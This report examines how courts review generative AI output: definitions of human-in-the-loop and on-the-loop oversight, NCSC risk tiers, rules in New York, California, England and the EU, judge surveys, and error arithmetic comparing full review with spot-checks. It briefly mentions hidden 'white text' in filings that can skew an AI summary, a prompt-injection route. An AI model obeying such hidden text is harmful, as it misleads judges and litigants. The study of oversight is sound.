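# Human Review of Generative AI Output in Court Operations: Checking Every Document or Spot-Checking

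## What it means to keep a human in the loop or on the loop in a court

Courts have begun to use generative AI to read filings, transcribe hearings, research the law and draft documents. Because the software makes mistakes, advisers to American courts recommend that a person oversee it in one of two ways, human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop. *Generative AI in legal* (Runyon, 2025), an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, gives a court example of each. A law clerk (a lawyer who assists a judge) is in the loop when they use AI to research case law and check that the references are legally sound. A clerk in the court office is on the loop when they monitor an established robotic process that extracts data for the case management system and spot-check the data for accuracy.

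The examples differ not only in how much is checked but also in the kind of work and its timing. The law clerk works on open-ended research, probably a handful of authorities at a time, and presumably finishes before the judge relies on any of them. The office clerk watches a stream of small, similar items from software that has already been running for some time, and Runyon does not say whether the data enter the live record before or after the spot-check.

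### The two definitions

Runyon takes the terms from *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools*. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that advises US state courts, published the document in August 2025 with the Thomson Reuters Institute, through a joint AI policy consortium. In the document, human-in-the-loop means active engagement, in which a person "actively interacts with, monitors, and potentially revises the AI's output before use". The person's tasks include checking facts and revising the output, and only a human makes the final decision. Human-on-the-loop means supervision, in which a person "monitors the output of an AI system" in a general way and ensures that the work is acceptable for its purpose. NCSC assigns supervision to minimal-risk uses and active engagement to moderate- and high-risk ones.

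The on-the-loop definition mentions monitoring output but not sampling it. Monitoring could mean reading every item quickly, watching a chart of rejected filings, or reading one item in fifty with care. Runyon gives spot-checking as an example but does not include it in her own definition of on the loop, "monitoring automated processes and intervening when needed". The words "before use" appear only in the in-the-loop definition, so a person on the loop might look at output before it takes effect, afterwards, or both.

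In this report, human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person checks each AI output, and can change or reject it, before anyone uses it. Human-on-the-loop oversight means that a person supervises the process, checks some of its output and steps in when something is wrong. Full review means that a person reads every output of a given kind before use, and a spot-check means that a person reads a sample, before or after use.

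### Where the phrases come from

In March 2024, the National Center for State Courts' interim guidance, *AI and the Courts*, recommended a "Human-in-the-Loop" approach to American courts that were trying out chatbots. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are older and come largely from the debate on autonomous weapons. Military planners describe combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In 2009, the US Air Force's plan for unmanned aircraft, *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, predicted that by 2047 machines would complete that loop in microseconds or less. Humans would then be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions.

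Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, set out definitions that many later writers repeat. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to have any effect, a qualification that matters for courts. It reported doubts about the human supervision of an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, though it classed that system as automatic rather than fully autonomous. It quoted Peter W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare, who had written that the operator has only half a second to override the machine. Five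 months later, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) asked whether one operator could exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment over a dozen such weapons.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase human-in-the-loop to three other roots: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; weapons, where the person authorizes consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's corrections become training material. A court clerk may do all three in one sitting. In Charlotte County, Florida, the filing software adds each staff correction to its store of knowledge, according to Smart Cities Connect, so a clerk who fixes an entry also changes how the software treats later ones.

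The meaning of "on the loop" has loosened. It used to describe someone like a weapons operator, who watches each engagement as it happens and can stop it. Now it also covers a court clerk who samples last week's data, when it is too late to intervene. Security specialists keep the older sense. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (also abbreviated NCSC) uses "on the loop" for people who monitor an AI system's activity and can intervene, the technology news site DIGIT reported in August 2026. A court's IT department and its clerk's office could therefore both promise a human on the loop and mean different arrangements.

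### What the labels run together

Either label leaves open how many outputs a person reads, when, how carefully, and with what power over the result.

A single system can have a human in the loop for some documents and not others. Henry Sal (2025), writing in *On the Docket* for the software vendor Tyler Technologies, reports that Palm Beach County, Florida, automates more than 50,000 documents a month and completes "human-in-the-loop" reviews for about half of them. It also matters how documents are chosen for review. Charlotte County's software extracts the data from filings that appear to be in order and sends the questionable ones to staff, so staff don't see a random sample. If the software misreads a filing without flagging it, no person sees the filing unless someone also spot-checks those that went straight through.

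In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the timing of review should be judged by whether the person can act before the output takes effect, not by elapsed time. If a court holds a night's entries until a clerk releases them in the morning, the clerk reviews them before use, even though hours have passed. A clerk who looks at an entry five minutes after it goes live reviews it after use if it triggered a hearing notice within the first minute. The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* describes a Texas court where staff came in on Mondays to find two and a half days' worth of filings that e-filing software had already approved but they had not yet reviewed. Staff felt permanently behind, and the court restricted the software to business hours.

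The depth of a review is harder to see from outside. A reviewer can skim an AI summary for sense or compare it line by line with the filing, and can confirm that a cited case exists or read it to see whether it supports the point. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns policing, argues that AI saves the promised time only to the extent that people relax their oversight. This argument is persuasive for legal analysis, where a thorough check repeats much of the work. It seems weaker for data entry, since comparing a case number with the page it came from takes less time than finding and typing it.

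Baum and Laux consider the reviewer's power the basic difference between the two roles. They compare the reviewer to a gate if outputs need the reviewer's approval, and to a switch if the reviewer may only intervene. When the clerk is off sick, filings that need approval pile up, while the others go through unread.

### Three hard cases

| Case | How many outputs someone reads | When | How deeply | Power of the reviewer |
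|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves 300 entries an hour | All | Before use | About twelve seconds each | Must approve |
| A public chatbot answers and nobody reads the answers first | None at first, perhaps a sample of the logs later | After use | Depends on the court | Can change only later answers |
| A judge signs a draft that a law clerk checked | The law clerk reads all of it, the judge all or part | Before use | The law clerk against sources, the judge perhaps for sense | The judge must sign |

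A clerk who signs off on 300 documents in an hour, at twelve seconds each, is in the loop by position. Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, but they don't think it makes the clerk an overseer, because an overseer must be prepared and able to intervene. NCSC's definition requires meaningful review and fact-checking, so it probably wouldn't count the clerk as in the loop. Twelve seconds might be enough to check one case number against an image of the page, but not a form with a dozen fields. A colleague who spent the same hour on 15 documents, at four minutes each, would be only on the loop but would examine those documents far more closely than the clerk examines any of the 300. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, which turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. On-the-loop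 control also has a weakness in that account, because it depends on vigilance that decays.

A clerk cannot approve each reply from a chatbot that helps people at midnight. NCSC has worked with the Alaska court system on a chatbot that guides residents through probate forms, as the State Justice Institute reports. Once such a tool has launched, staff can oversee its replies only by reading logs. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a similar arrangement outside the courts, in which tutors read students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers, and classes it as on-the-loop oversight with a delay. The delay is serious in a court because a person who received the wrong filing deadline may have missed the right one by the time a clerk reads the log. NCSC makes a human in the loop mandatory for moderate- and high-risk tools, including public-facing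 ones, but also says that the level of oversight for public-facing tools "will vary", which is in some tension with that requirement. A court can do some of the oversight before launch, for instance by restricting the chatbot to topics that staff have tested. Baum and Laux call such limits, which people set beforehand and revise with experience, anticipatory oversight.

For the signed draft, whether someone is "in the loop" depends on whose work is being described. The judge is in the loop for the order, because no order exists without a signature. The law clerk is in the loop for the draft only if the judge's office requires the check; otherwise, the clerk may intervene but doesn't have to. Neither fact shows who compared the citations with their sources. Dividing the work is reasonable, and other fields do it on purpose. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026)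 describe a hospital where a radiologist overrides a wrong AI output for one patient while a safety officer looks for patterns across many patients. Each of them has a defined task. If a judge instead assumes that the law clerk read the cases, while the clerk assumes that the judge will, the judge can sign an order that nobody checked.

### What the software does in court offices

Filings are the largest stream. eFileTexas (2024), the state's electronic filing service, described a process in which software robots handle each filing in sequence. The first monitors the queue and locks each new filing. The second downloads the document and classifies it. The third compares the data the filer entered with the data in the document, and the fourth accepts, returns or rejects the filing. The last updates the clerk's case management system. The Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized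 for Embracing AI* (2025) lists related work there: processing court records, indexing documents and reviewing applications for indigency, in which people ask to be treated as too poor to pay court fees.

Much of this predates generative AI. The Court Technology Bulletin (2017) reported on a "Clerk Bot" in Okaloosa County, Florida, that entered a filing's data in about two minutes, compared with seven for a person. Runyon's "established robotic process" may be this older kind of software, which affects how well her example applies to generative AI. Rule-based software that misreads one version of a form will tend to misread every copy the same way, so even a small sample of that form is likely to reveal the error. A small sample can more easily miss a generative model's errors, because the model can process nine similar filings correctly and invent a date in the tenth.

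AI can produce the record of a hearing. The Justice AI Unit of Britain's Ministry of Justice is piloting Justice Transcribe, which turns live speech into transcripts, structured case notes and hearing documents. In April 2026 the UK government announced a study of whether the tool could meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts. Courts also use AI to translate. A presentation by the South Dakota Unified Judicial System lists language translation among New Jersey's projects.

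Judges use generative AI for research and drafting. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) mentions its use for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. It also describes a federal magistrate judge in Florida who used AI to research a point during a hearing. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who is testing a tool called Learned Hand, uses it for research and might ask it for the controlling authorities in California, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). NCSC also lists administrative uses, such as summaries of meetings, first drafts of emails, routine notices and updates to internal dashboards.

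### Why the mistakes read well

Most of these tools are built on a language model, which writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or piece of a word, based on the request and the text so far. The model learns the style of judicial writing, and a great deal of law, from its training text. Citations follow a regular form, with two party names, a volume, a page and a year, so the model can produce one that looks right whether or not the case exists. Choosing likely words does not involve looking up the case. Some legal tools also search real sources and link to them, which makes checking easier, but NCSC warns that errors remain a risk even in tools trained for legal work.

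The usual name for such output is hallucination, which Mitchell and colleagues define as inaccurate or fabricated content that the system presents as fact. Readers have trouble noticing it. People tend to judge easily read text as true, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this finding to generative models, which write fluently whether or not they are accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A tired typist leaves misspellings and gaps that alert a supervisor to possible errors, but an AI draft usually has none. Generative output is also harder to test than the scores or categories that older systems typically gave, because a summary of a forty-page motion, for example, has no single correct version to compare it with.

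### Terms for errors and for reviewers

An error of commission is something false in the output, such as an invented case in a research memo, which the reviewer can look up. An error of omission is something missing that should be there. Suppose Judge Jessner's tool returned five controlling authorities and left out a sixth. A law clerk who checked the five would find each one real and correctly described, and would discover the gap only by searching independently or by already knowing the sixth case. Checking references, the task in Runyon's first example, therefore mostly helps find errors of commission.

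The error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error that matters for the task. Deciding which errors matter takes some judgment, since a misspelled street name may be harmless on an internal list but serious on a summons. The filing software in the Texas example got about 60 percent right at first, according to the National Center for State Courts, and almost 95 percent after it had learned from each clerk's office's data, so its error rate fell from about 40 percent to a little over 5 percent. As the error rate fell, staff spent less and less time on review, which shows how a court can drift from one form of oversight toward the other without a formal decision.

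The catch rate is the share of erroneous outputs that a reviewer who reads them notices and corrects. If a clerk reads twenty transcripts that each contain a wrong sum of money and corrects fifteen, the catch rate is 75 percent. A court cannot calculate this rate from its own log of corrections, because the log records only the fifteen errors the clerk caught. Researchers measure it with planted errors, which are mistakes they deliberately put into the material. The catch rate, the error rate and the number of outputs that people read together determine the residual errors, which are those that remain after review.

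Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. A clerk shows it by approving a hearing date that the software filled in, even though the filing open on the other screen gives a different date. Over-reliance is narrower and means accepting a wrong AI output on a matter that the person would have got right alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the European Union's AI Act, in its article on oversight, requires overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Deference can change over time. The same work cites Stevenson's 2018 research on Kentucky, where judges at first adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

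## What court rules ask of reviewers and what judges say they do

Nearly every court policy on generative AI requires someone to check the output. The policies differ on who must check, whether they must check every output, and what counts as checking. The policies show what courts expect of reviewers, and surveys show what judges say they do. Neither can show what share of errors reviewers catch. A court can require a "thorough" review without knowing whether thorough reviewers find 90% of errors or only 40%.

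### The four risk levels

NCSC ties the form of oversight to the risk of the task. The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (August 2025), from which Runyon took her terms, contains NCSC's most detailed scheme. Courts are not required to follow it.

| Risk | Oversight | Court tasks given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A person supervises (on the loop) | Spellcheck; meeting summaries; first drafts of emails and presentations; retrieving data from routine filings for internal use; routine dashboards; wayfinding kiosks |
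| Moderate | A person verifies the content (in the loop) | Research on a reliable platform; synthesizing legal information for internal drafting; transcribing a recording; help with routine procedural filings |
| High | A person reviews, revises and makes the final decision (in the loop) | Drafting a substantive opinion; predicting the risk of reoffending for pretrial release or sentencing |
| Unacceptable | No oversight is enough | Automated decisions about life and death, family relations, incarceration, health or housing; assessing a witness's credibility |

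The risk levels depend on how much harm an error could do and how easily a person could find it. Minimal-risk output is easy to verify under general supervision. Errors in moderate-risk work may delay a case, but a diligent reviewer can usually find and fix them. High-risk work involves interpreting or applying the law in ways that could directly affect someone's rights.

The consortium rejects human review as a remedy for the unacceptable uses. It extends the ban to cases where an AI first draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". In doing so, it concedes that review has a limit, because a judge who starts from a draft may lean toward its conclusion before checking any citations. But the consortium also allows AI to draft opinions as a high-risk use with a human in the loop, so each court must decide when a draft would sway the judge too much.

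For a clerk's office, the most important risk classification is that of data extraction. The February version of the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts' *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) classed retrieving data from routine filings as minimal risk without qualification. The August version adds the words "for internal use". A weekly count of eviction filings is plainly internal. A tenant's address that software copies into the case management system is harder to classify, because the system may print it on a hearing notice, and a tenant who never receives the notice may lose by default. If that counts as more than internal use, the task rises to moderate risk and a person must check every entry. That would rule out the spot-checking that Runyon gives as her example of on-the-loop work. The consortium doesn't settle the point, so a court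 with tens of thousands of filings a month has to decide it for itself.

Transcribing a recording counts as moderate risk and summarizing a meeting as minimal risk, even though the software usually has to transcribe the meeting first. The difference presumably depends on how people use the text. A committee can tolerate an error in its minutes, but a transcript that drops the word "not" from a witness's answer could mislead an appeal court. To verify a transcript completely, someone has to listen to the whole recording again, which takes most of a working day for a five-hour hearing. New York appears to rank transcription lower. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), a researcher who works for a New York appellate court, reads the state's policy as treating transcription and translation tools as less sensitive than tools for substantive legal work.

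The consortium classed opinion drafting as moderate risk in February and high risk in August, but the web page that introduces the February guide, NCSC's *Principles & practices for AI use in courts*, still lists it as moderate. Both levels call for a human in the loop, but the kind of review differs. A judge who relies on the web page will expect to verify the draft and check its quality. The August version also calls for "sophisticated human legal judgment". Confusingly, the web page describes the human in the loop for high-risk work as someone who provides "direct oversight and intervention when needed", which is close to Runyon's definition of a human *on* the loop.

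The consortium's statement that oversight of public-facing tools "will vary" seems more reasonable given its own examples. It rates public-facing tools in general as moderate to high risk but rates the courthouse wayfinding kiosk, which the public uses, as minimal risk. A kiosk that sends someone to courtroom 4 instead of courtroom 14 can make that person miss a hearing. The consortium is similarly inconsistent about office software, which it rates as minimal to moderate risk while saying that it generally needs only a human on the loop.

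NCSC also gives advice that, read literally, rules out on-the-loop oversight. According to its web page, "All AI-generated content should be reviewed for accuracy." The February guide from the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts ends with a checklist, and one item is whether the user personally reviews and verifies all AI-generated content before using it in any court-related work. A supervisor in Palm Beach County, where people review about half of the automated documents, would have to answer "no," and under the instructions any "no" marks an area that may need attention. Yet for minimal-risk uses, the same guide requires only a human on the loop.

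The checklist is probably meant for someone who asks for a draft email and reads it before sending it. The guide's principle on accuracy is looser and suits large volumes better. It requires "appropriate oversight" of every piece of information before anyone relies on it, and for minimal-risk uses the guide recommends systematic verification processes. A court could defend sampling its output under that principle, but not under the checklist.

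None of the oversight levels includes a numerical standard. A court that chooses on-the-loop oversight, for example, gets no advice on how many items to sample, how to pick them, or what error rate should make it stop using the software. The consortium recommends testing tools before and during use and setting thresholds for hallucination rates, but it doesn't propose a threshold.

### Duties in New York, California, England and Europe

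Other bodies have written duties for judges and staff, though not all are equally binding. New York's interim policy, which appears in the New York courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), took effect in October 2025 and binds every judge and employee of the state courts. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), issued in October 2025, covers clerks, judicial assistants and support staff as well as judges. California's rule 10.430, from the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), took effect in September 2025. The Administrative Office of the US Courts gave federal courts interim guidance in July 2025. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act governs human oversight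 of high-risk systems.

| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | How thoroughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York interim policy | Any judge or employee who uses a generative AI program | All content the program produces for them | "Thoroughly", with any revisions needed to make it accurate, appropriate and free of unfair bias |
| Guidance for England and Wales | The judge or staff member who uses the tool | Any information the tool provides | Accuracy check before use; judges must also read the underlying documents |
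| California rule 10.430 | Staff for any task, judges for tasks outside adjudication | AI material that they create or use | "Reasonable steps" to verify it and correct errors |
| US federal interim guidance | Judges and staff who use AI | All AI output | Review and independent verification |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system | The system's operation and output | In proportion to the risk, with the ability to disregard output and stop the system |

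New York's duty is the broadest, and its policy also specifies a method for reviewing AI summaries. If a user passes a summary to colleagues who will rely on it, or releases it to the public, someone must check it against the original. The policy recommends AI summaries because reading the material oneself would take "an enormous amount of time", but comparing a summary with every page uses up much of the time saved.

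The New York policy is also written as if each output has a user, the person who typed the request. That works for a law clerk using a chatbot, but when software processes filings overnight, nobody has requested any particular entry, and the policy doesn't identify who must review it thoroughly. The policy also has no lighter tier of review for routine work, so it offers little support for a New York clerk's office that wants to spot-check generative output.

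Under the guidance for judges in England and Wales, the duty to read the underlying documents may matter more than the duty to check the output. If an AI summary of a witness statement leaves out the witness's admission that it was dark, a judge could check every sentence of the summary and find no error, but might notice the gap after reading the statement itself. The guidance also warns of "white text", hidden wording in a filing that software can read and a person can't see, which could skew a summary for no visible reason. For research, it recommends AI mainly as a reminder of material that the judge would recognize as correct. Judges should also discuss with their clerks and assistants how those staff use AI, which could keep a judge and a law clerk from each assuming that the other has read the cases.

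California's wording gives courts more discretion. A court's policy must require "reasonable steps" to verify accuracy, according to slides by the Judicial Council of California. The ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* quotes the duty as falling on those who "create or use" AI material, so it applies to both the clerk who generates a notice and the colleague who sends it. What is reasonable presumably depends on the task. For a jury instruction it would mean reading every line, but for 50,000 extracted case numbers a court could argue that a well-designed sample is enough. The binding rule covers judges only outside their adjudicative role, and an advisory standard covers their adjudicative work, where the risk is highest. The binding rule also required any court that didn't ban generative AI to adopt a policy by December 15, 2025. Sawicki (2026)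 reported in *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules*, for the legal news service Law360, that most of the state's 58 superior courts had chosen to allow the technology by March 2026.

Like New York's policy, the federal guidance asks that everything be verified. It also warns judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and it encourages individual courts to write their own policies.

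Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, but it does not require anyone to read each output. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act. The article warns about automation bias, but it requires separate confirmation by two people only for systems that identify individuals remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A European court could therefore probably satisfy Article 14 by having a supervisor check a sample of outputs, if sampling suited the risk. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judicial authorities research facts and law or apply the law to facts. It excludes purely ancillary work such as anonymizing judgments, so much of what a clerk's office does falls outside Article 14. The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the date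 for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

New York's Part 161, in force since June 2026 according to Williams, offers judges a model rule for people who file papers. Under that rule, a signature certifies that the signer has checked the filing for invented material, and signers who haven't checked risk sanctions. Unlike most of a clerk's data entry, a filing also has an opponent with a motive to check it.

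### Whether the rules rest on evidence

Williams argues that such rules substitute procedure for evidence. The study examines about ten New York instruments and sets of materials, mostly addressed to lawyers but including the interim policy for judges and staff. Its central idea, drawn from research on how people use automation, is that people rely on a tool appropriately when they accept its correct output and reject its errors. To do so, a reviewer needs to know how often the tool fails at the task, how much damage a failure does, and how likely someone is to catch it in time.

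Research on legal AI mostly addresses how often tools fail. Williams cites tests in which general-purpose models answered 58 to 82 percent of case-law queries wrongly, and others in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. The models in those tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to the tools clerks use now. Williams makes the general point that a measurement holds only for one version of a tool on one task, and both change. Without current figures, a reviewer cannot tell how much time to spend checking a summary.

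According to this argument, institutions that lack evidence fall back on measures they can order, such as written policies, training, pilots and human review. The New York courts' technology division, for example, approves AI products, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, and the policy leaves open whether it suits a given task. The division also ran a two-month pilot of Microsoft's Copilot Chat with more than 200 judges and employees, and the courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported that the vast majority of the early feedback was positive. That is weak evidence about review, because people can like a tool and still miss its errors. Williams also cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case from Mississippi in which a lawyer filed invented material despite the law firm's written policy requiring independent verification.

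The argument is strongest for errors of omission, which a reviewer can find only by repeating the research. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot discharge the duty "even in principle". This seems right for legal research. The argument is weaker for summaries, because a judge who follows the English guidance and reads the source can check the summary against it.

Williams goes too far in claiming that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents because each one is unique. A court could collect 200 AI research memos, have a librarian look up every citation, and report the share of memos with an invented case. Williams's own list of requirements for a better system begins with failure rates for each task. According to the study, measurement has worked in eDiscovery, where software sorts the documents in a lawsuit by relevance, because the set of documents is fixed,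 people can establish the right answers at reasonable cost, and a rate is a sensible standard to apply. The same conditions hold for a clerk's office that extracts case numbers and hearing dates. If such an office has no error rate for its software, that is because nobody has counted the errors, which could be done at fairly low cost.

Defenders of the rules can answer that the rules assign responsibility even when nobody knows the error rates. The New York committee prioritized its policy because judges and staff were already using AI, and waiting for good measurements would have left that use without any rule. Once a policy names the person responsible for a document, a law clerk has a reason to check every citation, and a supervisor has grounds to act if the clerk doesn't. Judges have long signed orders based on law clerks' research without measuring how often clerks are wrong. Williams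 accepts part of this argument and describes certification as a way for someone to take personal responsibility for a filing, whatever the tool produced.

This answer justifies having the rules, but it doesn't show whether the people they name catch many errors. If a clerk has no realistic chance of finding an error, holding the clerk responsible for it doesn't help the litigant it harms. Courts could also write rules that produce evidence of how well review works. According to Williams, New York keeps the prompts of judges and staff as institutional records open to audit. An auditor could sample those records, compare the AI's answers with the finished documents, and see which errors survived review.

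### What judges report

Amy Cyphert, a law professor who helped interview judges for NCSC, said in West Virginia University's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026) that researchers "didn't actually have much data" on judges' own use of AI. Two studies, both with fieldwork in late 2025, have begun to provide that data.

The larger is a survey by researchers at Northwestern University and a federal judge. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 federal judges, stratified by type of court, and emailed them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. In total, 112 judges (22.3 percent) responded. Bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate, at 33.7 percent, while only six of the 51 appeals judges sampled responded.

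More than 60 percent of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent. Two of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. By their own account, then, these judges rarely used AI for the work that NCSC rates as high risk, and those who reviewed AI output were typically checking research.

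The survey had no question about whether or how judges check AI output, so its only information on checking comes from comments that judges chose to add. At least four described a rule in their chambers that staff must verify AI research. One wrote that AI "is never to be trusted and always must be verified", and that citing invented cases was grounds for dismissal. A judge with no official policy said that anyone may use AI but must answer for the result.

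Other comments describe errors. One judge's law clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI memo were fake. The clerk had already done the research and could compare the two memos, which makes errors much easier to find than in ordinary review. Another judge had heard from a colleague about an AI transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. A third worried about glossing over nuance when editing other people's work and expected AI to multiply that risk. That worry is more relevant to catch rates than any of the chambers rules, because it concerns what a conscientious reviewer misses.

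Judges reported widely varying AI policies for their chambers. One in three permits AI, 20.4 percent formally prohibit it, 17.6 percent discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1 percent have no official policy. Training also varies. New York bars its judges and staff from using generative AI until they complete a course, but 45.5 percent of the federal judges said their court administration had offered no training, and another 15.7 percent were unsure.

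The survey also shows that self-reports can be unreliable. In the first question, 38.4 percent of judges said they never used any of twelve listed tools. Two questions later, 51 percent chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of those judges had just reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges may have made a mistake or used AI infrequently. If some judges answer inconsistently about whether they use AI, their answers about how carefully they check its output would call for even more caution.

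Judges also answered for their staff, and some wrote that they did not know whether their law clerks used AI, so those judges can't vouch for the clerks' checking either. Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about nine percentage points for a question that splits the judges evenly. This margin accounts for chance in which judges were sampled, but not for the possibility that the 390 judges who never replied differ from those who did. Judges who had signed orders citing invented cases, for example, may well have been less likely to reply.

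The other study covered fewer people in more depth. For NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*, researchers from the same consortium that wrote the risk levels held hour-long, anonymous interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states in October and November 2025. The group included trial judges, appeals judges and chief justices. All 13 used generative AI, but the researchers had chosen judges known as early adopters, so this result can't be generalized to other judges.

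In the passages quoted in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, these judges routinely stressed that a judge must verify any AI output. Several added that checking reduces the time AI saves, and that they had stopped using it for legal research because "it did not save them time in the end". This evidence, which comes from people who favor the technology, supports the argument that AI saves time in legal research only to the extent that people relax their checks.

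Some of the judges treated the tool like a judicial intern and gave it only questions to which they already knew the general answer. They could then recognize a wrong answer and might even notice a missing case, so they probably caught more errors. But this limits the tool to the questions on which judges need the least help. Those who experimented with using it to draft opinions said they did so only after deciding the case independently, which guards against the subconscious influence the consortium worries about.

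Many of the judges had seen an AI tool cite a fictitious case or misdescribe a real one. Their reports show that judges catch some errors, but, like a court's log of corrections, they leave out the errors that nobody noticed. The training the judges requested included how to spot hallucinations and other errors, which suggests that at least some of them doubted their ability to do so.

A third set of interviews supports the same conclusion and has the same limits. For a report on hallucinations, Thomson Reuters (2026) drew on 17 interviews in November and December 2025 with experts in the United States and Canada, nine of them judges or judicial officers. Its core recommendation, that humans remain the final arbiters of accuracy, does not establish how reliable those humans are. In a separate survey with NCSC, Thomson Reuters found that most responding courts did not allow AI for court business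 and that overreliance on technology was among their top concerns.

The respondents in both the Northwestern survey and the NCSC interviews were judges. Much of the high-volume review happens in clerks' offices, where staff compare software-generated entries with scanned filings all day. Neither study has data from those staff on how many entries they check in an hour or what they do when the queue gets long.

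## How many errors full review and spot-checks leave behind

The number of errors that survive review depends on the share of AI outputs staff read, the error rate, and the catch rate. A court can choose the first but has to measure the other two. Suppose a clerk's office uses AI to extract data from 10,000 documents a month. The software makes an error that matters in 2 percent of them, and a clerk who reads a faulty document corrects it 60 percent of the time. That catch rate is hypothetical but plausible. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found an average of 57 percent of the defects in code and design documents.

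### Errors left and hours spent

Let *p* be the error rate and *c* the catch rate. The office's 10,000 documents include 200 faulty ones. Under full review, clerks correct 120 of these and miss 80. A document stays faulty only if the software got it wrong (probability *p*) and the clerk missed the error (probability 1 − *c*). The residual error rate is therefore *p*(1 − *c*), or 0.8 percent.

In a spot-check, clerks never read most of the faulty documents. If they read a random share *s* of the documents and correct only the errors they find, they correct a given faulty document with probability *sc*, and the error rate falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *sc*). A 5 percent sample contains 500 documents, about 10 of them faulty. The clerks correct about 6 of those, leaving about 194 faulty documents overall.

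| Invented office, one month | Full review | 5% spot-check |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read | 10,000 | 500 |
| Faulty documents among them | 200 | 10 |
| Faulty documents corrected | 120 | 6 |
| Faulty documents left | 80 | 194 |
| Residual error rate | 0.8% | 1.94% |
| Staff time at four minutes a document | 667 hours | 33 hours |
| Staff time per corrected document | 5.6 hours | 5.6 hours |

The four-minute figure comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which estimates from caseloads and staffing that attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend that long, on average, reviewing a request for a default judgment in a debt case. The files average about 55 pages, so the attorneys have less than five seconds a page. Four minutes is more than enough to check a case number and a hearing date, but far too short to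 check a summary of a long motion.

Full review would occupy about four full-time clerks in the hypothetical office, while the spot-check would take one clerk less than a week. Both methods take 5.6 hours of work per corrected document, because errors are no more common in a random sample than in the full set. Spot-checking therefore saves the court money by leaving errors uncorrected in the documents that clerks don't check.

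Reading the sample more carefully barely changes this. A perfect reader of the 5 percent sample would correct 10 documents instead of 6 and leave 190. Full review would do worse than that only if it caught fewer than 5 percent of errors. If the clerks reading all 10,000 documents tired and their catch rate halved to 30 percent, they would still leave fewer faulty documents, 140.

A spot-check can do much better when many errors share a cause. Suppose 100 of the 200 faulty documents use an outdated form that the software always misreads. A sample of 500 gives reviewers about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of those 100. If staff recognize the pattern, they can search for every filing on that form and correct all 100. About 97 faulty documents would then remain, not many more than after full review. This works best for rule-based software, because a generative model's errors may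 not follow a pattern that staff can search for.

### What a court can learn from a sample

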